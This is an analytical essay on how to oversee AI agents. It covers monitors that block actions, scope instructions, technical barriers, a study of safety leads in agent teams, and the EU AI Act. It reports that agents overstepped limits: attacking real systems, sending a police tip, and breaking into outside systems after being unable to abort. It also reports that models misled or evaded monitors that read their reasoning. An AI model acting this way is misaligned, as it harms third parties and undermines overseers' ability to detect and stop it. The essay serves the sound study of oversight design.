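A monitor that can stop an agent doesn't slow it down while everything goes well, so competition puts less pressure on this design. Its weakness is detection. AISI stopped all of its runs within an hour of the first alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun up to three days earlier, so stopping the runs faster would have made almost no difference. The alert came from general security monitoring that detected unusual data leaving the system, because AISI had not built any monitoring for the evaluation itself.

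Some actions can't be undone, so even immediate detection comes too late. Once Claude had submitted the police tip, stopping the run could not retract it. A monitor has to block such actions before they take effect, which usually leaves no time for a person to review them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a testing environment, as well as unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The human no longer has to notice the problem, but still decides what to do once the agent has stopped.

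The scale of modern testing makes some division of this kind hard to avoid. After finding the fourth of its earlier incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work. The search found no others as serious as the four already known.

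Automated monitors can also miss misbehaviour. When Anthropic tested several on its earlier incidents, its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because it too accepted Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated. OpenAI has found that Astra-class models could evade monitors of this sort, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. A monitor that mainly checks what an agent did should be harder to mislead than one that relies on the agent's reasons.

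These tests also somewhat overstate how well the monitors work, because Anthropic ran them on cases it already understood. In October, it reported that new tooling had also blocked every case in that month's report. It still switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that the monitoring worked, so it was not ready to rely on monitors alone.

### Limits set before the task begins

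Setting limits in advance requires no human attention during the run. The person who sets them has to foresee what an agent might try, but can take their time and consult other people.

Clear instructions about scope greatly reduce attacks. AISI repeated the ten scenarios most likely to lead Astra to attack, stating more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. If AISI picked the ten scenarios using those same 50 runs, some of the drop would have happened anyway, but a fall from 52% to 8% is too large for that to be the main reason.

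The earlier incidents fit this result. None of Anthropic's four prompts stated which systems were in scope, and AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Some overstepping is therefore closer to misunderstanding than defiance, and an operator can prevent it with a few sentences of clear instructions.

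Even at eight per cent, ten runs of such a scenario would have a 57% chance of producing at least one full attack. An operator who can't accept that risk needs technical barriers as well as instructions. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But the people who wrote the prompts thought the tests were cut off. A barrier can fail without anyone knowing, so someone has to test it before the agent starts work.

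Barriers may also make an agent look less capable than it is. AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI now plans finer controls on what its agents can reach, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. A security firm testing a customer's network could copy all three, although the last would be difficult because nobody knows in a real test whether a permitted way in exists. Anthropic's and AISI's accounts both suggest that agents are most likely to overstep when they can't find a permitted way in.

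On this evidence, limits and a few enforced approvals make better use of a person than step-by-step approval, because the person can exercise judgement where there is time for it while software handles fast detection. But no experiment has compared the four designs on the same task, and the incidents come from organisations that chose to publish their failures.

### Making one agent responsible

Operators now run teams of dozens of agents, as Anthropic did in the collegiate defence contests, which is too many for one person to follow. Agents could check one another, but Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that this often fails. They compared single Claude agents with teams of Claude agents on tasks where a safety goal conflicted with a business goal.

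One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals were incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average to $1,445.

Teams of one manager and eight programmers mostly gave up more safety than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, a team's program had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap between team and single agent of the five, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from that of a single agent, or from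 a team's behavior on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. For the sepsis task, they estimated the following gains across all five models.

| Change to the team | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A group chat | 12.5 (could be due to chance) |
| A written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 |
| One agent as safety lead | 26.4 |
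| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every agent that it was responsible for safety, or requiring agents to report concerns to the manager. The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in ordinary teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix the harm they found. The safety lead was responsible for checking the whole system and could change any file. On the news task, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly, and the lead helped less consistently without the written specification.

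With a safety lead, the teams caught more sepsis cases but spent more money. The lead changed which goal took priority when catching sepsis conflicted with limiting spending, which is the authority reason for oversight. The teams would have scored worse with the lead on a test that measured only cost.

The results don't show that a human lead would do as well, because the lead was an AI agent, all the models were Claude, and none of the tasks involved hacking or an opponent. To match what the lead did, a person would need the same ability to test the whole system and change any part of it, and would otherwise be only a nominal supervisor.

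### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses some of these problems for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under another article, organisations that use these systems must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

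Making people aware of automation bias may not help much. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training about it did not help people notice problems that the machine had failed to report, and most of the 2026 incidents were of this kind. The requirements for a stop button and anomaly detection address such problems better, provided that the alert arrives in time.

None of this is in force yet. The EU had planned to apply most of the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Even then, the article will rarely apply to hacking agents, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include security testing and the Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

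Microsoft has tried to regulate the model's behaviour instead of the supervisor's. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the company had drafted a code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement targets what Anthropic calls persistence. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of whether it changes what models do.

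A model can follow such a rule only if the operator gives it a way to end a task without completing it. In Anthropic's January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
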